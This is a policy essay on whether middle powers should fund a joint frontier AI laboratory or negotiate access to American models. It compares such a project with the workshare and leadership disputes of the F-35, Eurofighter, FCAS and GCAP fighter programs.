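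An aligned country may have to adopt the superpower's standards, and it loses access to the rival's technology. It also has few alternatives if the superpower's priorities change. Chatham House therefore recommends a written agreement that guarantees access and states when either side may suspend it. The country should keep enough engineers to evaluate foreign systems and preserve its option to leave. It should also bargain hard when it aligns, while it can still withhold sites, energy or market access.

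### Competence and control

A leader offers partners an organization that can already do the job. Lockheed Martin led the F-35 from the start of full development and delivered it, whereas Dassault and Airbus never settled who would lead the FCAS fighter. In AI, partners would join developers with working models, trained staff and enormous data centers. *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) reports a similar argument from a private roundtable in Washington, where participants warned that countries building complete AI systems of their own could lose a decade reinventing what others already have.

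However, the F-35 doesn't prove that leadership alone produces results. The United States had the final say, but it also paid most of the development cost and planned to buy 77 percent of the aircraft. A project led by Britain or France could have a single design authority, but it would have a smaller budget. The F-35 also had long delays and cost overruns despite having one leader.

The main objection is that the leading country can change the terms. Joining one phase of the F-35 program did not guarantee a place in the next, and GAO noted that Washington could exclude a partner that refused to share legitimate costs. The United States removed Turkey from the program in 2019, and its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed how suddenly it can restrict AI. Belfield mentions a harsher case, the Manhattan Project, in which Britain and Canada gave the Americans research and scientists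 but had no part in the decisions. After the war, the Americans denied them access to the bomb.

Supporters reply that partners gain bargaining power from what they supply. A country that makes a jet's tail can refuse to deliver it until its partners provide more money, work or technology, which Kapstein calls the "hold-up" problem. For AI, Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to put their chip factories, researchers and electricity into a project that excludes the United States.

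This protects a partner more when its contribution is harder to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands real leverage. Turkish companies, by contrast, made F-35 parts that others could learn to make. British and Canadian researchers can take jobs in California whatever their governments threaten. As Belfield admits, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defense, so they would hesitate to use the leverage they have.

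### What Washington offered in 2026

In 2026, the United States offers allies products and a place in the supply chain, but no F-35-style partnership in building a frontier model. The main program is American SI Exports (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The Commerce Department chose 33 consortia for the program, and they receive priority export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The department is also setting up a center as the main gateway for these exports (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026).

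Kennedy and colleagues describe the plan as it stood in June. Approved providers would sell a "full stack", the whole range of technology needed to run AI, with government help on licenses, financing and sales. Companies from allied countries could supply parts of it. A separate State Department program is meant to speed up trade in AI-related materials (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to use the exports program as economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

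Washington opened the F-35 program to allies, but Burton (2021), in *As Allies Design Fighter Aircraft, the United States Faces a Decision*, wrote that the Air Force and Navy were keeping their next fighter programs secret and closed to them. Burton, who works for Boeing, argued that this secrecy, along with strict export controls, made allies more determined to build their own jets, and that Washington should share more.

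If Kapstein is right, the F-35 partners got their offer because the Pentagon feared losing European customers. American AI companies can already sell to most allies without giving them a share in development. A credible rival project might lead Washington to offer better terms, so even middle powers that would prefer an American-led project have a reason to invest in a project without the United States.

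## The case for buying access unless a joint project is fully funded

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie Endowment fellow who priced a joint frontier project at about $500 billion, thinks middle powers should normally leave building frontier models to the Americans. He thinks they should secure access to those models, use them well and hold on to industries that the United States needs. If that stopped working, they should build a frontier model together and pay the full price. He objects to the cheaper projects in between. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes the full-price option in detail. Leicht wrote it in June, just after an American directive led Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 model, and he expects some readers to take it as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work.

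### What an access deal would contain

An ordinary subscription to an American model gives a customer little protection against price rises, rationing or a cutoff. As Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives*, governments should instead negotiate national agreements with the main developers. Each agreement would cover the government's own use and set minimum terms for private customers.

A country can protect itself against price rises mainly by using software that lets it swap one model for another. Rationing is harder to prevent, because a developer that runs short of chips will serve its preferred customers first. Leicht suggests buying from several suppliers with data centers in different places, and building more computing capacity at home. He admits that no contract can rule out a complete cutoff, so he would also keep secure domestic data centers for national security work and a weaker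 model from a close ally as a fallback.

A country would offer a developer computing capacity to get it to sign. American developers are short of capacity, and Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from its competitor xAI. In a "compute-for-access" deal, the host country offers sites, electricity and quick construction. In return, the developer promises the host's companies the same models that American companies can buy. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that the promise might hold because a developer that broke it could lose its electricity supply, leaving its data center idle. If Washington ordered the developer to break the promise, that potential loss would give the company a strong financial reason to lobby against the order.

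Leicht told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a country would need to offer something like a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, for example. But OpenAI also backed away from its part of that deal, citing energy prices and copyright, so companies aren't reliably better partners. At the time of the interview in June, Leicht knew of no deal that included the guarantee he describes.

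Even a deal that worked would protect a country less than it might hope. Leicht points out that the June shutdown wouldn't have violated such a deal, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. Equal treatment helps only when Washington would otherwise block foreign companies from a model that American companies can use. It also doesn't cover restricted early releases. Anthropic first shared its Mythos model with selected organizations so they could fix security flaws, and Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the initial list included no firms or governments outside the United States. According to ORF Middle East, a Singaporean minister told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume early access to every frontier model. Leicht thinks allies will have to meet American standards on cybersecurity and on ties to China to get on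 such lists.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless in a real crisis if the US government decided to end a deal. Leicht replied that allies mainly need to be secure enough to be trusted, and that a small incentive might then lead somebody involved to speak up for them. That could win an exemption in ordinary times, but it is weak protection for a country that runs its hospitals on the model. Forethought, a research organization, discusses a much stronger guarantee, in which allies would demand kill switches on American data centers in case the United States cut off their access once it no longer needed them, but Washington would be very unlikely to agree.

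### Using AI well and having something to bargain with

Access is worth paying for only if a country uses it. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by three guest authors for the London defense think tank RUSI, argues that Britain and Canada can't win a race to build ever larger models but can win one to use them. For most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model close to the best is good enough, and the benefits come from fitting it into existing work on a large scale. The commentary makes an exception for some military uses, where a model may have to be faster than an adversary's.

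Under the proposed partnership, Britain and Canada would fund defense AI that is ready for use, buy systems together, share standards and safety tests, run joint military trials and exchange staff. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The two countries wouldn't have to divide the design of a single product, so they would avoid the workshare disputes that trouble fighter programs.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also want middle powers to compete on adapting AI to their governments and economies. But Leicht is more wary of using second-best models. He argues that in cyberattacks or financial trading, how good a model must be depends on the opponent's model, so no fixed level of ability is enough. He is less sure about the rest of the economy. If a factory needs two years to bring a new material into production, learning about it a few months late may hardly matter.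 If most industries are like that factory, a cutoff would be a nuisance, and free open models could do much of the work in the meantime.

Leicht also wants middle powers to own assets that American AI companies can't easily replace, such as chipmaking equipment, memory chips and factories that can quickly test and build what an AI model designs. He would have governments screen foreign bids for the companies that hold these assets, because the owners may not realize how valuable their companies could become.

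In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj thinks allies should pool these assets and negotiate for access as a bloc. The bloc could include the Netherlands with ASML's lithography machines, South Korea with memory chips, Japan with chipmaking equipment, and Canada and Norway with energy. He concedes that ASML has so far produced almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate over defense, finance or trade. That is evidence against Belfield's idea that allies could restrain Washington with supply-chain threats. Brookings advises against using supply chains to apply pressure at all, since that would invite a confrontation.

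As guywj acknowledges, Washington could break up his bloc by making separate offers to its members, but it could do the same to a joint laboratory. The allies could find out whether they would stick together much more cheaply with a bargaining bloc than with a $500 billion project. If they did stick together and still couldn't get reliable access, the same coalition could then build a model.

### What the $500 billion would buy

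Leicht describes his budget as an order-of-magnitude guess and warns that his computing figures in particular "might be off by a lot". The total below is the sum of his separate estimates.

| Component | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in secure data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
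| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The chips would draw five to six gigawatts, about as much as one large American laboratory has on order. Leicht's figure is more than ten times the Blueprint's estimate for a leading cluster in 2028, partly because he budgets for all of a laboratory's computing. Besides training its main model, a laboratory runs experiments, uses its own coding agents for research and uses a lot of computing for the later stages of training. He considers the low costs quoted for Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run.

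Brookings reports that five American companies expect to make over $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, while Leicht's project would average about $125 billion a year. He thinks this comparison overstates the gap, because those companies also need computers to serve billions of customers. The project could use nearly all of its computers for research in its first years.

About seven founders would share $2.5 billion of the staff budget. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, although the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year, come to less than $5 billion over four years. Another 3,000 or so technical staff would cost $40 billion, or more than $3 million each per year. The project would pay in cash what American laboratories pay largely in shares, and would spend at least $10 billion more to replace the shares recruits forfeit by leaving. Leicht wants mostly former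 employees of frontier laboratories because they bring those laboratories' methods with them. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to get harder as the laboratories share less information internally.

The project would also need American AI agents, which already do much of the programming at the leading laboratories. Anthropic restricts the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models, and other companies may follow. Until the project had its own agents, its engineers would work more slowly than their competitors.

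Leicht describes the $80 billion for compensation as "effectively a package of bribes". It would fund electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centers, and dividends for people the project harmed. Such spending is unusual in a technology budget but sensible, because the project would take years to produce anything, and in that time voters could lose their jobs to AI or come to dislike it.

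When asked who would accept such a loss, Leicht compared the project to a warplane, which governments buy because they need it, not to make money. But a fighter can serve for decades, whereas Leicht thinks a new frontier model would keep its value for about three months. The coalition would have to keep paying after the first four years unless it could build a software business good enough to fund the next models. He thinks building that business would be even harder than building the first model.

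### Members, chips and government envoys

Only a large bloc could pay for this and hope to withstand American retaliation. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. The EU has money and industry but no frontier laboratory, Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia have good data center sites. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate with the project, and other countries could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

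Leicht would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join but doubts that they would be reliable members. All three want American security guarantees and still have fairly good relations with Washington, which they may see as their best route to frontier models. They also have little reason to rely on the EU, because it has often failed to build what it announced. The United States could offer any one of them large data centers and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht would rather start without a doubtful member than lose it halfway through. He thinks more episodes like the June shutdown might change the three countries' minds.

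Britain and Japan founded GCAP without the United States, but they didn't have to give up their F-35s to do so. With a frontier AI project, they might have to choose between joining and keeping access to American models, because Washington could make that access conditional on staying out.

A joint project might also struggle to get chips. Leicht doubts that an administration worried enough to restrict Fable 5 would willingly sell three million chips to a project intended to match it. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia depends on these supplies and wants a wide range of customers, so it might lobby for the project in Washington. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet. Members would use up leverage they could otherwise use to negotiate access deals, and the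 threat would be weaker without Japan and South Korea, which are among the countries with the most to withhold but would probably not join.

The project would be a company organized like an American frontier laboratory. Its founders would run the technical work and would need a record of choosing good research directions and building large organizations quickly. Offices in several cities would let it recruit more widely and spread the economic benefits. It would buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but break up their old structures. Leicht thinks top researchers see these companies as having failed and wouldn't join a continuation of them. "Airbus for AI", by Tan and colleagues, instead proposes keeping such firms as national partners.

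Governments would own the company and communicate with it through "project czars". Each member would appoint a senior political figure to the role, supported by technically capable officials. The czars would explain the company's needs to ministers and warn the company when it was about to breach a limit that mattered to governments. They would also warn governments whose demands were slowing the work. They would take no part in technical decisions.

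This is a much weaker role than a customer such as NETMA has in a fighter program. It might prevent ministers from turning a training run into a jobs program. But Leicht doesn't explain who would decide when the czars disagreed about questions that are both technical and political, such as whether to release a dangerous model or which country's data center to expand first. His plan relies on governments being willing to leave the company alone when they have just borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars.

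### The argument against half measures

Leicht expects politicians to look at this budget and ask for a cheaper version, probably a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that this would be a mistake whatever Washington does. If American models remain available, a country can import a better model for much less than it would cost to develop its own. If Washington closes access because the best models have become decisive for security and the economy, a model that is months behind won't protect the country.

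Staying only a few months behind may also be harder than it sounds. A laboratory could do all its own research more slowly, but that costs nearly as much as leading and earns much less. Most followers save money by learning from the leaders. They study what new models can do and sometimes train their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models, a technique called distillation. They can do this only while they have access to frontier models. A cutoff would therefore increase the need for the follower while causing it to fall further behind.

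Leicht thinks a cheap project can even do harm. Officials who have spent a few hundred million on a national model may keep waiting for it to succeed when they should be negotiating for access. They may also push companies and public agencies to use it, which leaves them with worse tools than their foreign competitors. *The Moonshot* itself accepts some protection from American competition, but only for a project that can reach the frontier.

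The European Future AI Initiative is a half measure by this standard, since its reported initial funding is about 0.25% of Leicht's budget.

### What a weaker model is still worth

Many outcomes fall between open and closed access. Washington might delay foreign releases by two months, allow price increases or suspend a model temporarily, as it did in June. A ministry with an older model on its own computers could keep working through any of these. The best reply to Leicht is that a follower is insurance, so it should be compared with having no model during a cutoff rather than with having the best one.

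Leicht accepts part of this. In February he suggested that European allies might keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback, and *The Moonshot* concedes that followers provide secure access for uses that don't need frontier models. They also let companies train models on confidential data and slightly weaken American developers' bargaining position. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, as long as governments didn't mistake them for a route to the frontier. His case against half measures is therefore strongest against a large joint project that promises frontier AI but only produces a follower.

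Downloading and storing open models is a cheaper form of insurance, which Brookings recommends as a fallback. A joint follower would have to offer more, such as a team able to repair and update the model, and a supply that didn't depend on American or Chinese companies continuing to publish theirs. That independence could matter soon, since Leicht sees signs that Chinese developers are abandoning open release. But in a long cutoff, the follower would lose much of its value as it fell further behind the frontier.

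The bargaining argument is harder to dismiss. Abecassis and colleagues expect models with strong general abilities to be "valuable cards" in negotiations over AI, and a buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse bad terms. Reed suggested presenting an open follower to Washington as a welcome alternative to Chinese models. Leicht answered that the Americans would hate it. If the follower stayed four months behind, American companies would have only four months to profit from each new model before a free one undercut them, and terrorists would get the new model's dangerous abilities after the same delay. But if a follower would hurt American companies that much, a promise not to release it openly should be worth something to Washington, though using the follower as leverage could also provoke retaliation.

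Kapstein attributes the F-35 partnership largely to American fear of Europe's rival fighters. Those fighters lacked the American jet's stealth, so the partnership lends the bargaining argument some support. But they were serious programs with government orders. A follower would probably need to make a similar commitment before Washington changed its terms. That could cost far less than $500 billion but far more than Europe has committed to its new laboratory.

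Leicht's strategy has a timing problem. He would switch to the full project if Washington blocked access deals or restricted chips even for data centers in allied countries, provided governments were willing to pay. But the project needs American chips, so a chip ban could make it impossible just when it became justified. Leicht also estimates that every six months of delay adds at least $100 billion to the price, which would reach about $600 billion by December 2026. He recognizes that political awareness will probably come too late, which is partly why he expects the project never to happen. To keep the option open, a government would have to recruit partners and researchers and secure chips while access to American models still seemed safe.

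## Whether sharing out work by country damages the product

Tan and colleagues would forbid permanent national quotas in a joint AI company, and Leicht would keep governments out of technical decisions. Both fear that national politics would produce a worse model. Fighter programs have divided work by fixed national shares, by competition and by equal partnership, and their record supports part of that fear.

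### Fixed shares on Eurofighter

Eurofighter's governments used *juste retour*. Each declared how many aircraft it planned to buy and received a share of the work equal to its share of the total order. They agreed on the development shares in 1988, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Britain's Parliament. Hansard (1998) gives the later production shares, and *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) gives the orders behind them.

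| Country | Planned orders, 1988 | Share of development | Planned orders for production | Share of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37.42% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29.03% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 19.52% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14.03% |
| Total | 765 | 100% | 620 | 100% |

The production shares are simple division. Britain planned to buy 232 of 620 aircraft, which is 37.42 percent.

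A percentage doesn't determine who builds what, so the partners bargained over that too. Matthews and Al-Saadi explain that the outcome depended partly on the firms' skills, their work on the earlier Tornado jet, and political trades. BAE Systems builds the front fuselage, Airbus in Germany the center fuselage, Leonardo the left wing and Airbus in Spain the right wing. The partners competed hardest to design 42 major systems, work that involves the most valuable skills, and BAE got half of the systems.

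The same percentages apply further down, to nearly 800 pieces of equipment. Airbus in Spain, for example, is responsible for communications. The German firm Rohde & Schwarz leads the work on the radio, with suppliers in Britain, Italy, Spain and Germany. Below this level, for raw materials and cheap fittings, companies simply look for the best offer.

NETMA, the governments' purchasing agency, tracks how much work each country's firms have done. A country that has fallen behind gets the difference in cash or extra work. At the end of each contract period, a country's share of the work should match its shares of the cost and the aircraft.

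### Germany's smaller order

The rule caused trouble when orders changed. After the Cold War, the German defence minister, Volker Rühe, cut his country's planned order from 250 aircraft to 140 to save money. Given the other partners' eventual orders, an order of 140 would have entitled Germany to about 24 percent of production. Britain's procurement minister was willing to let Germany have 27 or 28 percent because of what it had spent on development. A German industry executive called the dispute a "very stupid struggle", according to FlightGlobal.

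The journalist Andrzej Jeziorski reported that program officials hoped Germany would raise its order to about 180 aircraft to keep a 30 percent share of the work. Germany did so in early 1996. A British minister told Parliament that this had "largely resolved" the question and that British industry would get some £9 billion of work (Hansard, 1996).

Germany added 40 fighters to its order at least partly to protect factory work, because each country's share of production depended on how many aircraft it bought. This rule protected the other partners, since a government couldn't promise to buy 250 aircraft, get a third of the production jobs and then buy only 140. But it also gave Germany a reason to buy aircraft that its defence minister had been trying to do without.

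The work shares later stopped matching the orders. By 2009 Britain had cut its order to 160 and Germany to 143, but the percentages stayed the same. Germany has since ordered 58 more Typhoons, including the 20 in Airbus' *Germany orders 20 new Eurofighters to strengthen air superiority* (2025), bringing its total to 201. British firms are still guaranteed 37 percent of the work, even on new German and Italian jets, as the British minister Luke Pollard confirmed in UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds*. It is hard to call this a fair return, but leaving the shares alone is probably sensible, because recalculating them would mean moving tools and skilled jobs between countries on an aircraft that has been in production for over 20 years.

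### Duplicated factories and divided software

Each partner also has its own final assembly line. Marrone lists them at Warton in England, Manching in Germany, Turin in Italy and Getafe in Spain. Four lines cost more than one, but there is no sign that they make the aircraft worse.

Dividing the software did more harm. The Typhoon is aerodynamically unstable, which makes it agile but means computers have to correct its flight constantly. Each of the four countries was responsible for part of the software for one unit of the flight control system. When the British company GEC Marconi put the parts together, they didn't work properly and had to be sent back. The only rig that could test the computers running together was at the German company DASA, so Marconi could test them only one at a time.

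*Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* (Brown, 1995) reports that British auditors considered work-sharing the main cause of a three-year delay. Marconi believed it could have done the job alone for a third less, though it may have been biased because it had to share the contract. Matthews and Al-Saadi describe a similar problem with the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Companies in three places abroad made the electronic parts from British drawings, then sent them to Britain for assembly and testing. Any part that failed had to go abroad again for repair.

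Eurofighter GmbH, the company managing the program, had too little power to solve such problems. The journalist Douglas Barrie reported at the time that the auditors found it couldn't impose its authority because the lines of accountability were "blurred". A chief engineer with real authority might have put the whole control system in one place, or at least moved the test rig. Dividing the work and having nobody in charge of the whole both did damage, but it's impossible to tell from the Eurofighter record how much each did.

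The finished Typhoon is still a good aircraft. Consultants for the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) found it compared well with its peers in air defense, the role it was designed for. Sharing the work may even have improved the engine. Matthews and Al-Saadi cite the economist Keith Hartley, who argues that four companies pooling their experience built a much better engine than one of them would have built alone.

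Sharing caused more trouble once the aircraft was in service. In 2011 the National Audit Office found that BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce were largely meeting their targets under maintenance contracts that Britain had signed on its own. Under some of the contracts that all four countries shared, spare parts and repairs came slowly and parts ran short, so the air force had to strip some Typhoons to keep others flying. The comparison is imperfect because supplying parts and maintaining jets are different jobs, but it is consistent with sharing making support worse.

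### Competition on the F-35

Britain did very well out of the F-35's open competition for subcontracts. Its companies make at least 15 percent of each aircraft by value, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025). In 2003 Britain planned to buy 150 of about 3,165 aircraft, or just under 5 percent, so *juste retour* would have given it about a third of the work it won.

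Good engineering only partly explains Britain's industrial benefit from the F-35, because Britain was also the only top-level partner. *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme*, a summary of the same audit, attributes part of the benefit to Britain's early commitment.

Governments had joined the program partly to get work for their industries, and some of the other partners thought their firms were winning too little. In 2003, GAO reported that Lockheed Martin planned to direct a limited number of contracts to partner countries whose firms had won less than their governments expected, which the company called "strategic best value" sourcing. So some balancing by country returned even in a program that had rejected quotas.

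A count of contracts also leaves out what kind of work a country gets. Italy has an F-35 assembly line, but Marrone writes that the country can expect industrial returns from GCAP that it could never have had from the F-35. Italy wants to help design an aircraft and understand its technology, and assembling an American design gives it little chance to do either.

Competition also requires someone with the authority to pick the winners. Lockheed Martin had that authority, within limits the Pentagon set. In the Franco-German program, Dassault asked for the same authority and its partners refused.

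### Dassault, Airbus and the end of the FCAS fighter

Dassault and Airbus agreed on a joint fighter at the Berlin Air Show in 2018, and the project ended eight years later, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026). Zanardi and Le Roy, in *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future*, trace the conflict to a change in how the work was shared. At first France and Germany were to split it evenly, with Dassault as prime contractor because of its experience. When Spain joined in 2019, the governments gave each country a third. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so Dassault was supposed to lead a partner with twice its share of the work.

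Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, argued that nobody could lead on those terms. In July 2025 he complained of facing "someone who carries twice as much weight as I do" and of having no right to choose his own subcontractors in the three countries. People would blame the prime contractor if the aircraft was late or flew badly, so he wanted matching authority. Dassault had also designed the Rafale, France's current fighter, without partners, so it had good reason to think it could design the next one.

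Trappier also wanted to protect Dassault's know-how. Germany demanded access to some of the company's technology, and he asked what would protect Dassault from competition if it shared its knowledge and governments canceled the program two years later. His concern was reasonable because Dassault's Rafale competes for export orders with the Eurofighter, which Airbus helps build.

Airbus had a good case too. Germany had joined to keep its own combat-aircraft industry alive. If Dassault chose the suppliers and kept its methods secret, German and Spanish taxpayers would pay for a large part of the aircraft while their engineers learned little. Germany and Spain might then have to buy the following generation of aircraft from France. Airbus considered the division of responsibilities unfair and said it couldn't benefit fully from joint development unless the partners shared knowledge. The companies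 also already had an agreement, and in June 2025 the head of Airbus's defense business, Michael Schoellhorn, said they should "go back to what was agreed upon and stick to it".

But the existing agreement was part of the problem. It made Dassault the leader and also made the three countries equal, without settling which principle took priority when they conflicted, so each company could defend its position by citing one of them.

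The deadlock lasted for years. In 2021 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said the open questions were intellectual property, the division of labor and leadership. A political compromise in late 2022 confirmed Dassault's role and allowed the next phase to begin, and France's procurement agency awarded a €3.85 billion contract for it. Yet Marrone reports that in October 2024 the head of that agency told the French parliament that FCAS was "an object that has yet to be defined". The partners planned to sign another contract, worth about €4.5 billion, in early 2026 to build a demonstrator aircraft.

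By mid-2025 both sides were threatening to leave. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised in August to settle the matter by the end of the year, but that deadline passed too. In March 2026 a French and a German mediator took over and failed to find a solution, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Trappier still insisted that Dassault could build the jet alone and opposed any co-management. As late as April, President Emmanuel Macron denied that the project was dead.

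Merz and Macron gave up on the joint aircraft at a summit in Montenegro in early June, and officials announced the decision on June 8. Both governments blamed the companies. A German official told AFP that the leaders had concluded the firms would not be able to agree on a joint aircraft, and an official in Macron's office expressed regret over the firms' failure to agree.

Other parts of FCAS continue, above all the "combat cloud", the secure network that would link aircraft and drones. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reports that the network may keep the FCAS name so that Macron doesn't have to declare the whole program dead. A network is easier to share than a jet because each country can connect its own aircraft to it.

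Workshare may not have been the only cause. France needs a jet that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany needs neither, and Rinke notes that Merz publicly questioned whether his air force needed a new crewed fighter. These differences would have made the aircraft a difficult compromise even if Dassault and Airbus had worked well together. Blaming the companies also suited both leaders, because the governments had approved the confused terms.

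Still, the companies' refusal to cooperate mattered. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) concludes that governments have few tools for making an unwilling company cooperate. Dassault could refuse because it had a successful jet to sell. It had also preferred to work alone in the 1980s, when France left the Eurofighter project and built the Rafale.

### GCAP's equal thirds

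GCAP's founders have separated work from orders. Each keeps an equal third of the program and of Edgewing however many jets it eventually buys, so the shares don't have to be recalculated if Italy cuts its order. The EH101 helicopter, described in the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), is a precedent. Britain and Italy split its development cost equally although Britain was buying more helicopters, and they divided the work mainly by hours of labor rather than by cost. Italy had joined mostly for the industrial benefits.

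Edgewing is meant to work as one company, with teams drawn from all three countries. Its customer, GIGO, has delegated powers under the treaty and shouldn't need to refer every decision to the three governments. The two organizations are based together in Reading, England, and their top jobs rotate every three years. The first head of GIGO's agency came from Japan, and Edgewing's first chief executive came from Italy's Leonardo.

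This arrangement hasn't eliminated national shares. Edgewing covers only the companies that integrate the whole aircraft. Rolls-Royce of Britain, IHI of Japan and Avio Aero of Italy are developing the engine under a separate framework, and firms from all three countries also work on the sensors and weapons. Marrone argues that Italy should seek a balanced share of the work, in both amount and quality. Every partner could ask for the same, but they can't all have the best work. Italy already complains that its partners share too little technology.

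The evidence from GCAP so far is encouraging but thin. The partners ratified their treaty, set up both organizations and signed a development contract, which FCAS's partners never managed for their demonstrator. Chatham House judged in June 2026 that GCAP was on "surer footing", but also reported that Britain's finance ministry feared the program's international structure would make costs hard to control. RUSI's *Five Innovations that Make Defence Procurement Faster and Cut Cost and Risk* reports that companies had invested about £800 million of their own money in the British part of the program by 2024. That investment gives them a reason to finish. But RUSI cautions that it won't be clear whether the new bodies can decide quickly until the program is running. They haven't yet had to give work that one founding country wanted to another country's firm.

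Setting up a joint company doesn't guarantee success either. In 2001 the National Audit Office found that the weakness of a British, French and Italian joint company had delayed a naval missile system by 19 months. The partners had created the company for that one project, it had no business of its own, and it struggled to act as a prime contractor. Edgewing is also a new company with a single project. It has the advantage of being the design authority, but its success depends on whether BAE, Leonardo and Mitsubishi let it use that power when its decisions go against their own interests.

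Germany's possible entry would strain the arrangement. If Germany became a full and equal partner, each founder's share would fall from a third to a quarter, and each would have to give up work its engineers may already have started. The trouble at FCAS began with the same kind of change, from halves to thirds.

### What partners in an AI project would fight over

Partners in a joint AI laboratory would probably argue over where to build data centers, who leads the research, hiring, and whose existing laboratory would form the core. Some of the work is easy to divide between countries, but some would suffer from being divided, as the Typhoon's software did.

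| Part of the project | Can countries divide it? |
|---|---|
| Running the finished model | Yes, each can run its own copy |
| Collecting data, testing safety, adapting the model to local languages | Yes, if one team sets the standards |
| Small experiments and the production of practice material | Mostly |
| The main training run | Only if the sites work as one system |
| Research staff | Between a few offices, but not by national quota |
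| The research lead and the main code | No |

Every member country could have a data center, which would bring construction work and investment, but splitting a training run among them is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In each step of a run like the one for Llama 3.1, the chips process up to 16 million fragments of text and combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next step. The whole run takes about a million steps, so if it lasts six and a half weeks, each step takes about four seconds.

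Suppose half the chips are in France and half in Germany. A full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. The chips would spend most of their time waiting. Engineers can build faster links, compress the corrections or exchange them less often. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, but it owns the network and one organization runs all the sites. A coalition could do the same if members let a single team control the machines on their territory. If each national center kept its own schedule, security rules and managers, the slowest center would hold up the others.

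Other computing is much easier to spread out. In the later stages of training, a model attempts huge numbers of problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Computers in different countries can generate those attempts, as long as they regularly receive the latest weights. Small experiments can also run anywhere. A country that didn't get the main cluster could still do useful work for the model, and its data center could later serve its own hospitals and ministries.

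Partners cannot divide the model itself the way Leonardo and Airbus divided the wings, because training adjusts all the weights together and no group of weights is a separate part for mathematics or Italian. Researchers can train some parts separately and join them afterward, but no leading developer is known to build its main model by assigning the parts to independent organizations.

The choices behind a training run are just as closely connected. The best mix of data depends on the size of the model, and both affect how much the weights should change at each step. When a run goes wrong, somebody has to decide within hours whether to continue, go back to an earlier copy or change the settings. A committee with one member per country would be a poor way to make that decision.

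A joint AI project needs one research lead with authority over the code, the experiments and the main training run. Governments could still rotate the chair of the board or the administrative head, as GCAP does, but they shouldn't rotate the research lead among countries on a schedule. A new lead might abandon the previous one's experiments, and a three-year term would span many generations of frontier models.

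National quotas would do the most harm in the small group that makes these decisions. A government that paid 20 percent of the cost might expect 20 percent of the senior researchers, but the best candidates won't be spread across the members in proportion to their payments. The project would do less damage by reserving training places for each country or opening offices in several cities. Researchers in a second office could take charge of a separate problem, such as safety testing, without having to share every decision with the first.

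The hardest fight would be over existing laboratories. If the coalition built its project around France's Mistral, France would be in Dassault's position, with the most experienced company and a claim to lead, and Germany or Canada would ask why they should pay to strengthen a French firm. If the coalition treated Mistral, Cohere and the others as equals, each would have to show its training methods to competitors. Trappier's question would apply even more strongly to AI labs. Dassault's knowledge is spread over thousands of engineers, test records and factories, whereas a researcher can explain a valuable training trick in one conversation, and nobody can take it back if the project collapses.

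Zanardi and Le Roy suggest a neutral coordinator, which worked for the Galileo satellites. The companies suspected one another of taking knowledge without sharing any. The European Space Agency eased this suspicion by controlling what information passed between them and defining each company's responsibilities. This approach suits a project with separable parts. It would work for AI laboratories that contributed data or tests, but the team in charge of the main training run needs to see everything.

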